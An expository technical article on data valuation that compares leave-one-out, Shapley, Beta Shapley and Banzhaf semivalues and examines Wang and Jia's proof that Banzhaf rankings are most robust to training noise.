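# Banzhaf and other semivalues for valuing training data when training is noisy

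## How data values are computed from training on subsets

Data valuation methods score each item of training data by what it contributes to the trained model. An item can be a single labelled photograph, one supplier's text archive, or a set of practice tasks for a language model. Engineers use the scores to find mislabelled examples and decide which data to keep. When several parties pool their data, the scores can also help decide how much each party is paid.

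An item's value depends on the other data used to train the model. A photograph of a cat is worth a lot to a model trained on ten cat photographs and almost nothing to one trained on a million, and adding a near-copy to the collection lowers its value. Valuation methods therefore train the model many times on different subsets of the data and record how its score changes when the item is added. They differ in how they average those changes, and the best-known average is the Shapley value. Training involves chance, so every recorded score is a little unreliable. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) argues that the Banzhaf value, a formula from the study of voting, ranks data more consistently under that noise.

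### Players, coalitions and utility

The terms come from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve together. Each item that receives a value is a *player*, and $N$ is the set of all $n$ players. A *coalition* is a subset $S$ of the players, and training on a coalition means running the training procedure from the start on only those items. The *utility* $U(S)$ is the resulting model's average score over the randomness of training, so a single run gives only a noisy estimate of it. For a classifier, the score is usually accuracy on held-out examples.

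The score of the empty coalition, $U(\emptyset)$, must be set by convention because there is no data to train on. *Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2022) uses the score of the best constant guess, while *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values* (Li and Yu) uses the score of a model with random initial weights. In the averages defined below, $U(\emptyset)$ enters every player's value with the same coefficient, so changing it shifts all the values by the same amount and does not affect their order.

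The *marginal contribution* of player $i$ to a coalition $S$ is the change in utility when $i$ joins, $U(S \cup i) - U(S)$. With $n$ players, each player has $2^{n-1}$ marginal contributions, one for every coalition of the other players, so a player in a group of ten has 512.

The cheapest way to value a player is to look at just one of them. *Leave-one-out* compares the full set with the full set minus the player:

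$$\phi_{\text{loo}}(i) = U(N) - U(N \setminus i)$$

The *Shapley value* uses all of them. It takes the average marginal contribution within each coalition size, and then the plain average of those $n$ results:

$$\phi_{\text{Shapley}}(i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=0}^{n-1} \binom{n-1}{s}^{-1} \sum_{\substack{S \subseteq N \setminus i \\ |S| = s}} \left[U(S \cup i) - U(S)\right]$$

Equivalently, the Shapley value of player $i$ is the average change in the coalition's value when $i$ joins, if the players join one at a time in a random order. This matches the formula because $i$ is equally likely to take any position in the order, and for each position, the players before it are a random coalition of the corresponding size.

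The *Banzhaf value* drops the intermediate step of sorting coalitions by size, and averages over all of them at once:

$$\phi_{\text{Banzhaf}}(i) = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus i} \left[U(S \cup i) - U(S)\right]$$

The Banzhaf value can also be interpreted in terms of chance, as the expected amount that player $i$ adds when a separate fair coin toss decides whether each of the other players is included.

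### Three sources of pictures

Suppose that three sources of labelled pictures, A, B and C, feed a classifier with ten equally common classes. A and B overlap heavily. C is smaller and covers different ground. Here are invented accuracies, in percent, for all eight coalitions:

| Coalition | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 10 | 56 | 52 | 34 | 58 | 68 | 66 | 72 |

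Source A adds 46 points to nothing (56 − 10), 6 points to B (58 − 52), 34 to C (68 − 34) and 6 to B and C together (72 − 66). Leave-one-out keeps only the last figure, 6. For the Shapley value, the two contributions to single sources average to 20, and the average across sizes is (46 + 20 + 6) / 3 = 24. The Banzhaf value is (46 + 6 + 34 + 6) / 4 = 23. The same arithmetic for B and C gives the rest:

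| Player | Added to nothing | Added to one other | Added to both others | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46 | 6 (B), 34 (C) | 6 | 6 | 24 | 23 |
| B | 42 | 2 (A), 32 (C) | 4 | 4 | 21 | 20 |
| C | 24 | 12 (A), 14 (B) | 14 | 14 | 17 | 16 |

Leave-one-out ranks C highest, while Shapley and Banzhaf rank it lowest, because A and B overlap. Removing either A or B lowers accuracy slightly if the other remains, so their leave-one-out values total 10 points, but removing both lowers accuracy from 72 to 34. Leave-one-out gives the right answer when exactly one source will be dropped, but it doesn't measure the effect of dropping more than one.

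Shapley and Banzhaf always rank three players in the same order. In both formulas, the gap between A's and B's values depends only on how much better A does than B alone and how much better it does beside C, and both weight these two differences equally. The two columns therefore differ by the same 1 point in every row. With four players there are three such differences, one for each number of companions (zero, one or two). Shapley gives each a weight of one third, whereas Banzhaf gives one half to the difference with one companion and one quarter to each of the others, so the rankings can differ when there are four or more players.

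### What the axioms require

Game theorists traditionally choose an average by listing the properties a fair value should have and finding which formulas satisfy them. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1953 that only one formula meets four such conditions, which Wang and Jia state for data as follows.

- *Dummy player*: if a player changes the utility of every coalition it joins by the same amount $c$, its value is $c$. An item that never makes any difference gets zero.
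- *Symmetry*: two players that are interchangeable in every coalition get the same value.
- *Linearity*: if the utility is a weighted sum of two others, so is each value. A player's value on the average of two tests is then the average of its values on each test.
- *Efficiency*: the values of all players add up to the utility of the full set.

*Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) notes that the last condition tacitly sets the utility of the empty coalition to zero. If that utility is not zero, the Shapley values sum to the utility of the full set minus that of the empty coalition. In the example, the Shapley values sum to 72 − 10 = 62, while the Banzhaf values sum to only 59.

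Kwon and Zou argued that machine learning does not need efficiency, the requirement that data values sum to total utility. They said the requirement may be neither sensible nor possible to verify in practice, and that most applications use only the order of the values. For example, someone cleaning a data set removes the lowest-ranked items. Multiplying every Shapley value by seven would violate efficiency but would not change which items are removed. Wang and Jia added that a utility such as accuracy often has no direct connection to money, so there is often no sum of money to divide.

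Someone who cares only about the order of the data has no reason to insist on efficiency. They still need some other reason to choose between Banzhaf and Shapley values, because a Banzhaf value is not a rescaled Shapley value and can put the data in a different order. Efficiency does matter to someone who wants shares of a total. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025), which values whole data sources for a language model, extends its method to Banzhaf and other weights but uses only Shapley in its experiments because of the efficiency property.

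The Banzhaf value has a partial substitute for efficiency, called 2-efficiency: if two players merge into one, the merged player's value equals the sum of their separate values. If A and B in the example are merged, the combined source adds 48 points on its own and 38 when added to C, so its Banzhaf value is 43, the sum of A's and B's separate values of 23 and 20. Its Shapley value is also 43, but the separate Shapley values of A and B sum to 45. Under the Shapley value, the total credit for a collection can therefore depend on whether it is treated as one player or two, so a supplier can gain or lose by splitting it.

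### From voting power to data

*Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) traces the Banzhaf value to a 1946 paper by Lionel Penrose. Penrose measured a voter's power by how much their chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half when everyone else votes at random. This excess is half the probability that the voter decides the outcome. To define the Banzhaf value in this setting, let $U(S) = 1$ if the members of coalition $S$ can pass a bill and 0 if they cannot. A voter's marginal contribution to a coalition is then 1 if the voter is decisive and 0 otherwise, and the Banzhaf value is the average of these contributions over all coalitions of the other voters.

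Penrose's work was forgotten. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, arrived at much the same measure in 1965 while criticising schemes that used weighted votes to satisfy the Supreme Court's "one person, one vote" rulings. The sociologist James Coleman reached it from another direction in 1971, apparently without knowing of Banzhaf. Coleman objected to the Shapley approach because a vote usually settles whether a body will act and leaves no spoils for the winners to share, an objection that is also relevant to data. Felsenthal and Machover accordingly separate power as influence over an outcome, which Penrose and Banzhaf measured, from power as an expected share of a fixed prize, which Shapley's value describes when applied to voting. Efficiency is a natural requirement for shares of a prize, but there is no obvious reason to require it of influence, and asking which data make a model better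 or worse seems much more like asking about influence.

### Everything that remains without efficiency

Once efficiency goes, there are infinitely many candidates. Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979), in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, a discussion paper that reached journal publication in 1981, worked out what they all look like. They called them *semivalues*. Besides linearity and symmetry they asked for monotonicity (if extra players never lower utility, nobody's value is negative) and for a weak form of the dummy condition, which says that when utility is simply a sum of individual contributions, each player gets its own. For a fixed number of players, the values that satisfy all this are exactly the ones of the form

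$$\phi(i) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus i} p_{|S|}\left[U(S \cup i) - U(S)\right], \qquad p_s \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{s=0}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{s}p_s = 1$$

Here $p_s$ is the weight on each coalition of $s$ other players. A semivalue is a weighted average of marginal contributions in which the weight depends only on the size of the coalition.

The proof starts from linearity, which means that a rule's values on a set of building-block games determine its values on every game. In each of these games, utility is 1 for coalitions that contain a particular group and 0 for the rest. By symmetry only the size of the group matters, so $n$ numbers determine the rule. For each of the $n$ coalition sizes, there is also a rule that averages only the marginal contributions at that size. These $n$ rules are linearly independent, so every rule is a linear combination of them. No coefficient can be negative.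 If the coefficient for size $k$ were negative, every player would receive a negative value in the game where a coalition scores 1 if it has more than $k$ members and 0 otherwise. Monotonicity forbids this, because extra players never reduce utility in that game. The condition on sums of individual contributions then forces the coefficients to add up to 1.

Dubey and colleagues also asked for a rule that works for any number of players at once. This yields a neater description. Each semivalue matches exactly one probability distribution $\xi$ on the interval from 0 to 1, with weights

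$$p_s = \int_0^1 t^{s}(1-t)^{n-1-s}\, d\xi(t)$$

A semivalue is the average amount player $i$ adds when a probability $t$ is drawn from $\xi$ and each of the other players is included independently with probability $t$. If every $t$ is equally likely, the result is the Shapley value. If $t$ is always one half, the result is the Banzhaf value. If $t$ is always 1, all the other players are included, and the result is the leave-one-out value. Fixing $t$ at some other probability $w$ gives what Li and Yu call the weighted Banzhaf value. Kwon and Zou proved that two semivalues whose totals agree for every utility function are the same semivalue. Since efficiency prescribes the total, the Shapley value is the only semivalue that satisfies it.

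Papers define these terms differently. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) calls any average weighted by coalition size a "probabilistic value". *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016) uses Robert Weber's older, broader definition, which also allows the weights to depend on who is in the coalition. Li and Yu reserve "semivalue" for rules that extend consistently to any number of players, so that adding a worthless player leaves the other values unchanged. A rule for three players that counts only coalitions of one other player cannot be extended this way. Most authors in data valuation use the term more loosely, following Wang and Jia, and call any average weighted by size a semivalue.

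### Where the weight falls

*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) gives perhaps the handiest way to compare semivalues: think of each as a probability distribution over the size of the coalition that the player joins. The distribution is uniform for Shapley and binomial for Banzhaf. For Beta Shapley, Kwon and Zou's own proposal, it is a beta-binomial distribution with two adjustable parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Setting both to 1 recovers Shapley, and raising $\alpha$ moves weight towards small coalitions, where Kwon and Zou found single items easier to tell apart. With ten players, and with $\alpha = 4$ and $\beta = 1$ as an illustration, the weights come out like this:

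| Other players in the coalition | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Beta Shapley (4, 1) | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% | 30.8% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 10% | 23.1% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 0% | 10% | 16.8% | 7.0% |
| 3 | 0% | 10% | 11.7% | 16.4% |
| 4 | 0% | 10% | 7.8% | 24.6% |
| 5 | 0% | 10% | 4.9% | 24.6% |
| 6 | 0% | 10% | 2.8% | 16.4% |
| 7 | 0% | 10% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| 8 | 0% | 10% | 0.6% | 1.8% |
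| 9 | 100% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Banzhaf gives every coalition the same weight, so the values in its column are largest for the middle sizes, which have the most coalitions. There are 126 ways to pick four of the other nine points and only one way to pick none. Shapley instead gives every coalition size the same total weight. The empty coalition gets a tenth by itself, and the 126 coalitions of size four share another tenth.

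The concentration grows with the number of players. With 1,001 players, about 95 percent of the Banzhaf weight falls on coalitions of 469 to 531 others. For a large data set, the Banzhaf value in effect measures how useful an item is to a model trained on about half the data. The user may instead want to know how useful the item is to a model trained on all of it.

### Environments as players

The mathematics does not depend on what the players are. Most of the literature treats single data points as the players, but the definitions work just as well for the environments in which developers train language models by reinforcement learning.

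In reinforcement learning, as Epoch AI describes it, the model gets a task and a set of actions it can take, and a grader scores its attempts. An update then makes the better outputs more probable. NVIDIA's documentation page *Environment Components* defines an *environment* by the task, the available actions, the state of the world that the model observes and acts on, and the rule for deciding success and reward. A *rollout* is one attempt at a task from start to finish. It may be a single answer or a long exchange in which the model calls tools and reads their output.

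In *RLVE* (2025), an environment has a question template, a program that generates problems, and a *verifier*, a program that computes the reward. In one environment the model must sort a list of numbers, and in another it must solve Sudoku puzzles. The Sudoku verifier checks the completed grid against the rules of the game rather than against a stored solution, because a puzzle may have several solutions. A player that is an environment can supply new practice problems indefinitely, whereas a data point is one fixed example.

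A *random seed* is the number that starts a program's random-number generator. In ordinary training, it determines things like the order of the examples. In reinforcement learning, it can also affect which attempts the model makes, and therefore what it learns from. Two runs with the same environments and settings but different seeds produce different models with different scores.

Treating an environment as a player means asking what training on it adds to training on some of the others. A coalition is the set of environments from which a training run draws its tasks. Every run starts from the same model, whose score before this training is $U(\emptyset)$, and ends with the same evaluation. According to *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the technical report for a language model trained this way, environments play the same role in reinforcement learning that data sets play in other training, and developers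 can build, test and version them separately from the training software.

The analogy leaves some decisions to whoever runs the valuation, including how to set the training budget. If every run gets the same number of rollouts, a new environment takes rollouts away from the others, so its marginal contribution combines the effect of training on it with the effect of training less on them. If the budget grows with the coalition, part of the contribution is simply the effect of more training. Both set-ups are legitimate, but they define different utilities and can produce different values. The evaluation also needs some care, because an environment that supplies part of the test will tend to look more valuable than one that doesn't. This overlap is possible in the software behind *INTELLECT-3*, where the same environment can be used for both training and testing.

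## Why equal weight on every subset tolerates the most noise

A single training run on coalition $S$ gives a noisy reading of its utility:

$$\hat U(S) = U(S) + \varepsilon(S)$$

where the noise $\varepsilon(S)$ averages zero over many runs and has standard deviation $\sigma$. A valuation based on single runs uses $\hat U$ in place of $U$, so the noise ends up in the values.

Training noise can be much larger than the effect of one data point. Wang and Jia compared the two on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. At each coalition size, they picked 20 random combinations of a coalition and an extra image, then trained 50 models with the extra image and 50 without it. In most settings, the change in accuracy was only about a tenth of its standard deviation, and coalition size made little difference to this ratio. An extra image can change accuracy a lot when the coalition is small, but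 so can retraining on the same few images. Both effects shrink as the coalition grows.

Training on each coalition several times and averaging the scores reduces the noise. Averaging $k$ runs divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{k}$, so raising that ratio from 0.1 to 2 would take 400 runs per coalition. With ten players there are 1,024 coalitions, so the total would be 409,600 runs.

Researchers who study training data attribution, which predicts how a model's outputs would change if its training data changed, use the same noise model and also average repeated runs. They commonly average five or more per subset, according to Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*. Vary and colleagues found that the variance between seeds was 3.43 times the variance between random subsets of equal size for a small image classifier,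 and 0.19 and 0.39 times for two language models. For the image classifier, averaging five runs still leaves noise with about two thirds of the variance of the signal. They also found a correction that estimates the noise variance from as few as two runs per subset and subtracts it. This corrects a correlation computed across many subsets, but it does not show whether any particular score was too high or too low, which a ranking of players would need.

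Other researchers change what they estimate. *MAGIC* (2025) fixes the random seed, so that outputs differ only because the data differ. The results then describe one particular model, and finding the average behaviour of the training procedure requires repeating the work over many seeds. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) attributes the whole distribution of results to the data. Some training examples change that distribution drastically without changing its mean, and a valuation based on expected utility misses them.

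Wang and Jia kept the expected utility and asked whether a better semivalue could make the results more stable without more runs per coalition.

### How much noise a ranking can absorb

The goal is to preserve the order of the values under noise, not their size, because most applications use only the order. Semivalues also differ in scale, so a change of one point can be large for one and trivial for another.

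No formula can protect the order of two players whose true values are almost equal, since the slightest noise can reverse it. Wang and Jia therefore considered only pairs that the true utilities clearly separate. For players $i$ and $j$, let

$$\Delta^{(k)}_{ij} = \binom{n-2}{k-1}^{-1} \sum_{\substack{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\} \\ |S| = k-1}} \left[U(S \cup i) - U(S \cup j)\right]$$

This is the average gain from having $i$ instead of $j$ in a coalition of $k$ members. The pair is *τ-distinguishable* if this average is at least $\tau$ for every $k$ from 1 to $n-1$.

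The size of a disturbance is its Euclidean length over all $2^n$ utilities:

$$\lVert \hat U - U \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_{S \subseteq N} \left[\hat U(S) - U(S)\right]^2}$$

The *safety margin* of a semivalue is the length of the smallest disturbance that can tie or reverse the values of a $\tau$-distinguishable pair. It is a worst-case measure because the minimum covers every pair and every utility function that separates the pair by $\tau$.

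Of the three picture sources, A scores 4 points more than B when each is alone (56 against 52) and 2 points more when each is beside C (68 against 66), so the pair is τ-distinguishable with $\tau = 2$. Leave-one-out compares A and B using only the scores beside C. Lowering the 68 by one point and raising the 66 by one point produces a tie, a disturbance of length $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4. The Banzhaf value uses all four scores and puts A ahead by 3 points. The shortest disturbance that closes this gap lowers both of A's scores by 1.5 points and raises both of B's by 1.5, and has length 3.

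### The proof

The general argument starts from the difference between two players' values. Coalitions that contain both players, or neither, enter both values with the same weight and cancel. What remains is

$$\phi(i) - \phi(j) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} q_{|S|}\left[U(S \cup i) - U(S \cup j)\right], \qquad q_s = p_s + p_{s+1}$$

$q_s$ is the sum of two weights because the utility of $S \cup i$ enters the values of both $i$ and $j$. It is added in $i$'s value, as the utility after $i$ joins $S$, and subtracted in $j$'s value, as the utility before $j$ joins $S \cup i$.

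The weights $q_{|S|}$ add up to 1 over all the coalitions $S$ in this sum, so the difference between two players' values is a weighted average of the gains from swapping one for the other. In the hardest case the definition allows, the average gain at every coalition size is $\tau$, and the two values differ by $\tau$ under every semivalue.

To close the gap with the smallest disturbance, an adversary would change each utility in proportion to its weight. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a disturbance can change the difference by at most its own length times the length of the list of weights. Each $q_{|S|}$ appears twice in that list, positive for $S \cup i$ and negative for $S \cup j$. The margin is therefore

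$$\text{Safe}(\tau) = \frac{\tau}{\sqrt{2\sum_{s=0}^{n-2}\binom{n-2}{s}q_s^2}}$$

Maximising the margin now means minimising a sum of squared weights when the weights must add up to 1. There are $2^{n-2}$ coalitions $S$ in the sum, so a second use of Cauchy–Schwarz gives

$$1 = \left(\sum_{S} q_{|S|}\right)^2 \le 2^{n-2}\sum_{S} q_{|S|}^2$$

The two sides are equal only when every $q_{|S|}$ is the same. The Banzhaf value has this property because all its $p_s$ are equal. Any other choice of weights puts extra weight on some coalitions, and a smaller disturbance concentrated on those coalitions reverses the order.

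Wang and Jia's Lemma C.1 gives the same formula without the 2. In the scaling used here it reads

$$\text{Safe}(\tau) = \tau\,\frac{\sum_{s}\binom{n-2}{s}q_s}{\sqrt{\sum_{s}\binom{n-2}{s}q_s^2}}$$

with a numerator equal to 1. Their proof counts one utility for each swap, although each swap involves two. The published margins are therefore too large by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. Leave-one-out in the picture example makes the error easy to see: the published margin is $\tau = 2$, but a disturbance of length 1.4 was enough to produce a tie. The factor is the same for every semivalue, so the Banzhaf value still comes first.

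Wang and Jia point out that other weights can tolerate as much noise as equal weights. The proof needs only the sums $p_s + p_{s+1}$ to be constant, so the individual weights can alternate between two numbers. With ten players, for example, a rule that counts only coalitions with an even number of other players would have the same margin. Wang and Jia see no natural reason to treat odd and even sizes differently. The stricter definition of a semivalue, which requires one rule for any number of players, also excludes these alternatives. Under that definition, with four or more players, the sums are constant only if the inclusion probability $t$ is always one half, which gives the Banzhaf value.

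### What "exponentially larger" means

Wang and Jia's published margins are

$$\text{Safe}_{\text{loo}} = \tau, \qquad \text{Safe}_{\text{Shapley}} = \frac{\tau(n-1)}{\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\binom{n-2}{k-1}^{-1}}}, \qquad \text{Safe}_{\text{Banzhaf}} = \tau\, 2^{n/2-1}$$

*Data Banzhaf: A Robust Data Valuation Framework for Machine Learning* describes the Banzhaf margin as exponentially larger than the leave-one-out and Shapley margins. The leave-one-out margin does not grow with the number of players, and the Shapley margin is always below $\tau(n-1)$. With 20 players, the published margins are $\tau$ for leave-one-out, $13\tau$ for Shapley and $512\tau$ for Banzhaf.

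These numbers do not mean that the Banzhaf value copes with exponentially noisier training runs. The length of a disturbance adds up errors over all $2^n$ utilities, and this total grows with the number of players even if each run is as noisy as before. Wang and Jia note in an appendix that the total is typically proportional to $\sqrt{2^n}$, which is also how fast the Banzhaf margin grows. Dividing each margin by $\sqrt{2^n}$ gives the tolerated error per training run, as a root mean square. For ten players, the figures are:

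| Ten players | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published margin | 1τ | 5.84τ | 16τ |
| Published margin per run | 0.03τ | 0.18τ | 0.50τ |
| Corrected margin | 0.71τ | 4.13τ | 11.3τ |
| Corrected margin per run | 0.02τ | 0.13τ | 0.35τ |

The published Banzhaf margin per run is $\tau/2$ for any number of players. The Shapley and leave-one-out margins shrink towards zero as players are added, which causes the exponential gap. At 20 players, the published Shapley margin per run is $0.013\tau$ and the leave-one-out margin is $0.001\tau$.

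The advantage also depends on measuring noise by its Euclidean length. If instead each score could be wrong by up to a fixed amount, with no limit on the total, every semivalue would tolerate the same error, $\tau/2$ per score. Suppose every coalition with $i$ but not $j$ scored $\tau/2$ too low, and every coalition with $j$ but not $i$ scored $\tau/2$ too high. The average gain from the swap could then vanish at every size, so no choice of weights would help. The semivalues would still differ in how many scores must be wrong to tie a pair. With ten players, errors of $\tau/2$ in two scores can be enough under leave-one-out, while the Banzhaf value requires errors of that size in 512 scores.

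### Independent noise gives the same order

Random seeds don't choose noise to upset a ranking, so it is more realistic to assume that each run's noise is independent and has the same standard deviation $\sigma$. The result for this case is derived from the formula for $\phi(i) - \phi(j)$ above and is not a theorem from Wang and Jia's paper.

Suppose each coalition is the subject of exactly one training run. Independent errors add in variance, so the noise in the difference between two players' values has standard deviation

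$$\sigma\sqrt{2\sum_{s=0}^{n-2}\binom{n-2}{s}q_s^2}$$

The same square root appears in the denominator of the safety margin, so a semivalue with a larger margin always has less noise in its pairwise differences. With ten players and 1,024 runs, the standard deviation of these differences is 0.088σ for Banzhaf, 0.242σ for Shapley and 1.41σ for leave-one-out.

Suppose that one player beats another by a tenth of σ at every coalition size, and that the noise follows a normal distribution. The Banzhaf value then puts the pair in the wrong order about 13 percent of the time, the Shapley value 34 percent, and leave-one-out 47 percent, which is little better than chance. Although all three valuations could draw on the same 1,024 runs, leave-one-out uses only two of the scores to compare a pair, while the Banzhaf value averages over 512.

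Wang and Jia ran a small experiment that closely matches these assumptions. They generated ten data points, trained a logistic regression on every coalition without randomness, and added normal noise of equal variance to each score. They compared the exact rankings with the noisy ones over 20 repetitions at each noise level. The Banzhaf value was the most stable, as Li and Yu also note. The experiment is a useful check on the mathematics, but it isn't evidence that real training produces equal noise, because Wang and Jia added equal noise by design.

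Equal weights also follow from a least-squares approximation. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, recount an earlier result by Peter Hammer and Ron Holzman. If we approximate the utility of every coalition by a constant plus a fixed contribution from each member, and choose these numbers to minimise the sum of squared errors over all $2^n$ coalitions, the fitted contributions are the Banzhaf values.

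If utility is such a sum, every semivalue gives the correct contributions when there is no noise. The Gauss–Markov theorem, a standard result about least squares, then shows that the unweighted fit has the smallest variance among all linear formulas that are right on average, provided the errors are uncorrelated and have equal variance. This holds for each player's value and for the differences between players. But real utilities are rarely simple sums, for example when data sets overlap, as A and B do. Marichal and Mathonet also studied fits that count some coalitions more than others. If each player joins independently with the same probability, and each coalition is weighted by its probability of forming, the fit gives the weighted Banzhaf values.

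### The size of the values

Wang and Jia proved a similar result for the values themselves. Their Theorem C.3 concerns the *Lipschitz constant*, the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\lVert \phi(U) - \phi(\hat U) \rVert \le L\, \lVert U - \hat U \rVert$$

holds for every pair of utility functions. A small $L$ means that noise in the utilities cannot move the list of values very far. The Banzhaf value has the smallest constant of any semivalue, $L = 1/2^{n/2-1}$. For ten players that is 0.063, and the formula in their proof gives 0.45 for Shapley and 3.3 for leave-one-out.

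They warn against relying on this comparison, because semivalues that don't satisfy efficiency have no common scale. In the picture example, C's value is 16 under Banzhaf and 14 under leave-one-out, while A's is 23 under Banzhaf and 6 under leave-one-out. An error of 3 points is small relative to A's Banzhaf value but large relative to its leave-one-out value.

The result about rankings is also preferable because the Lipschitz constants exaggerate how much less stable the Shapley and leave-one-out rankings are than Banzhaf's. For both methods, the disturbance that changes the values most moves every player's value by the same amount, so the order stays the same. With Shapley, for example, this disturbance raises the score of the full set and lowers the score of the empty one.

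### The case for planning for the worst

Wang and Jia gave three reasons against basing the definition on the actual distribution of the noise, although that might seem more sensible given that random seeds aren't adversarial.

The distribution of a model's performance across random training runs is hard to derive even when everything about the training is known. Perhaps the simplest case is a linear regression with a single parameter, trained by gradient descent on the full data from a random normal starting point. The parameter stays normally distributed at every step, but the model's squared error on the validation data follows a generalised chi-squared distribution, whose density is intractable. If each step instead uses a random batch of the data, as in most neural network training, even the parameter's distribution becomes intractable after the first step.

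A definition tailored to the noise would also be impractical to compute, because it would require the noise distribution for each of the $2^n$ coalitions. A margin tailored to the true utilities has the same problem, since it would require the true utility of every coalition, and if those were known, a noisy valuation would be unnecessary.

Finally, whoever chooses the semivalue may not know where the errors will come from. The data may be private until the valuation starts, and hardware faults, software bugs or deliberate attacks can change scores. Wang and Jia compare their approach to work on adversarial examples, in which researchers train models to withstand the worst small change to an input, and to differential privacy, which protects personal records against any attacker.

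The first two reasons are stronger objections to an exact theory of noise than to a rough one. A developer can train several times on each of a few coalitions and estimate how σ varies without deriving a distribution. Wang and Jia list the worst-case guarantee as a limitation because it may be too strict when the source of the noise is known.

The margin is strict. With ten players and equal noise, the total disturbance is about 32σ, so the corrected guarantee for the Banzhaf value no longer holds once σ exceeds $0.35\tau$. But if the noise is independent, the gap between the two players at that point is still 32 times the standard deviation of the noise in their difference, so a reversal is practically impossible. The margin is useful for comparing semivalues, but a poor guide to how much noise a particular valuation can tolerate.

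The definition does not depend on what causes a disturbance, so it also covers deliberate changes in how models are scored. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) found Banzhaf rankings the most robust to such changes on nearly every data set it tested. In *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, however, some changes to the utility disturbed Banzhaf rankings about as much as Shapley rankings. A new scoring rule can change many utilities in a coordinated way, and by more than any safety margin allows.

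The theorem also assumes exact values, computed from all $2^n$ utilities. Estimating values from fewer runs adds further error, which Wang and Jia left out because including it would make the margins depend on the estimator as well as the semivalue.

### The two premises

The result depends on a premise about the players and another about the noise.

The theorem requires one player to beat the other by at least $\tau$ at every coalition size, which is a strong condition. In the picture example it holds for only one of the three pairs. Source A beats C by 22 points when each is alone (56 against 34), but loses by 8 beside B (58 against 66), because A mostly repeats what B covers. B and C show the same reversal. Neither pair is τ-distinguishable for any positive $\tau$, so the theorem does not apply to them. When a pair does qualify, $\tau$ can be no larger than the smallest gap at any size.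 In a data set of thousands of images, swapping one image for another in a nearly complete coalition may change almost nothing, and $\tau$ is then close to zero however clearly the two images differ in small coalitions.

Assuming that the gap is the same at every subset size also simplifies the comparison between semivalues, because changing the weights then changes the noise but not the gap between the values. If the gap is concentrated at certain sizes, weights that favour those sizes can widen the gap between the values, possibly by enough to offset the added noise.

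One way to weaken this premise is to leave out some coalition sizes. *BANGS* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant of the Banzhaf value to choose which nodes of a network receive provisional labels during training. It adds only $k$ nodes in each round, so it gives equal weight to coalitions of up to $k$ members and ignores larger ones. Its safety-margin argument needs a gap between two players only at sizes up to $k$.

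The result depends on treating noise the same way for every coalition. The Euclidean length counts an error of one point equally whether the model was trained on a single image or on the full set. The derivation for independent noise likewise uses the same σ for every coalition.

The amount of noise differs between coalitions in Wang and Jia's own regression example. After $T$ steps of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the fraction of the parameter's initial variance that remains is $(1 - \eta g)^{2T}$, where $g$ is the sum of the squared inputs in the coalition. If $\eta g = 0.1$, about 12 percent remains after ten steps. If the coalition has twice the data, which doubles $g$, only about 1 percent remains. Li and Yu agree that the Banzhaf value is the most robust choice when, in their noise model, including a player and leaving it out contribute equal variance. When the two variances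 differ, Li and Yu prove that a different weighted Banzhaf value is best.

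## When other weights are more stable

In real training, the noise may differ between coalitions, and the gap between two players may change with coalition size. Either one violates a premise of the Banzhaf result, and other weights can then give more stable rankings.

### Noise that differs between coalitions

Li and Yu deal with unequal noise by adjusting $w$, the inclusion probability in the weighted Banzhaf value. A coalition of $s$ other players has weight $w^s(1-w)^{n-1-s}$, so raising $w$ moves weight towards larger coalitions.

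With ten players there are 1,024 noisy scores, and a full description of how their errors vary together takes 524,800 numbers. Li and Yu reduce these to three with a model they call *Kronecker noise*. The model gives each player two random numbers with mean zero, one for when the player is absent and one for when it is present. The error in a coalition's score is the product of $n$ such numbers, one from each player. The pairs are independent of each other and share the covariance matrix

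$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} \sigma_{11} & \sigma_{12} \\ \sigma_{12} & \sigma_{22} \end{pmatrix}$$

The variances of the "absent" and "present" numbers are $\sigma_{11}$ and $\sigma_{22}$, and $\sigma_{12}$ is their covariance. (The σ without subscripts is a standard deviation.) The noise in the score of a coalition with $s$ members has variance $\sigma_{11}^{n-s}\sigma_{22}^{s}$. If $\sigma_{22}$ is smaller than $\sigma_{11}$, each player that joins reduces the noise by the same factor. A positive $\sigma_{12}$ means that coalitions with nearly the same members tend to have similar errors, which might happen if all the runs start from the same random weights.

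Li and Yu then look for the semivalue whose results are least uncertain. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is higher when the possible results are more spread out. The covariance matrix does not settle the exact distribution of the noise, so they plan for the worst one. For a given covariance matrix, that is the normal distribution, and its entropy rises with the determinant of the covariance matrix of the $n$ values. The best semivalue is therefore the one that makes this determinant smallest. If $\sigma_{12}$ is smaller than both variances, it is the weighted Banzhaf value with

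$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_{11} - \sigma_{12}}{\sigma_{11} + \sigma_{22} - 2\sigma_{12}}$$

and with more than three players no other semivalue does as well.

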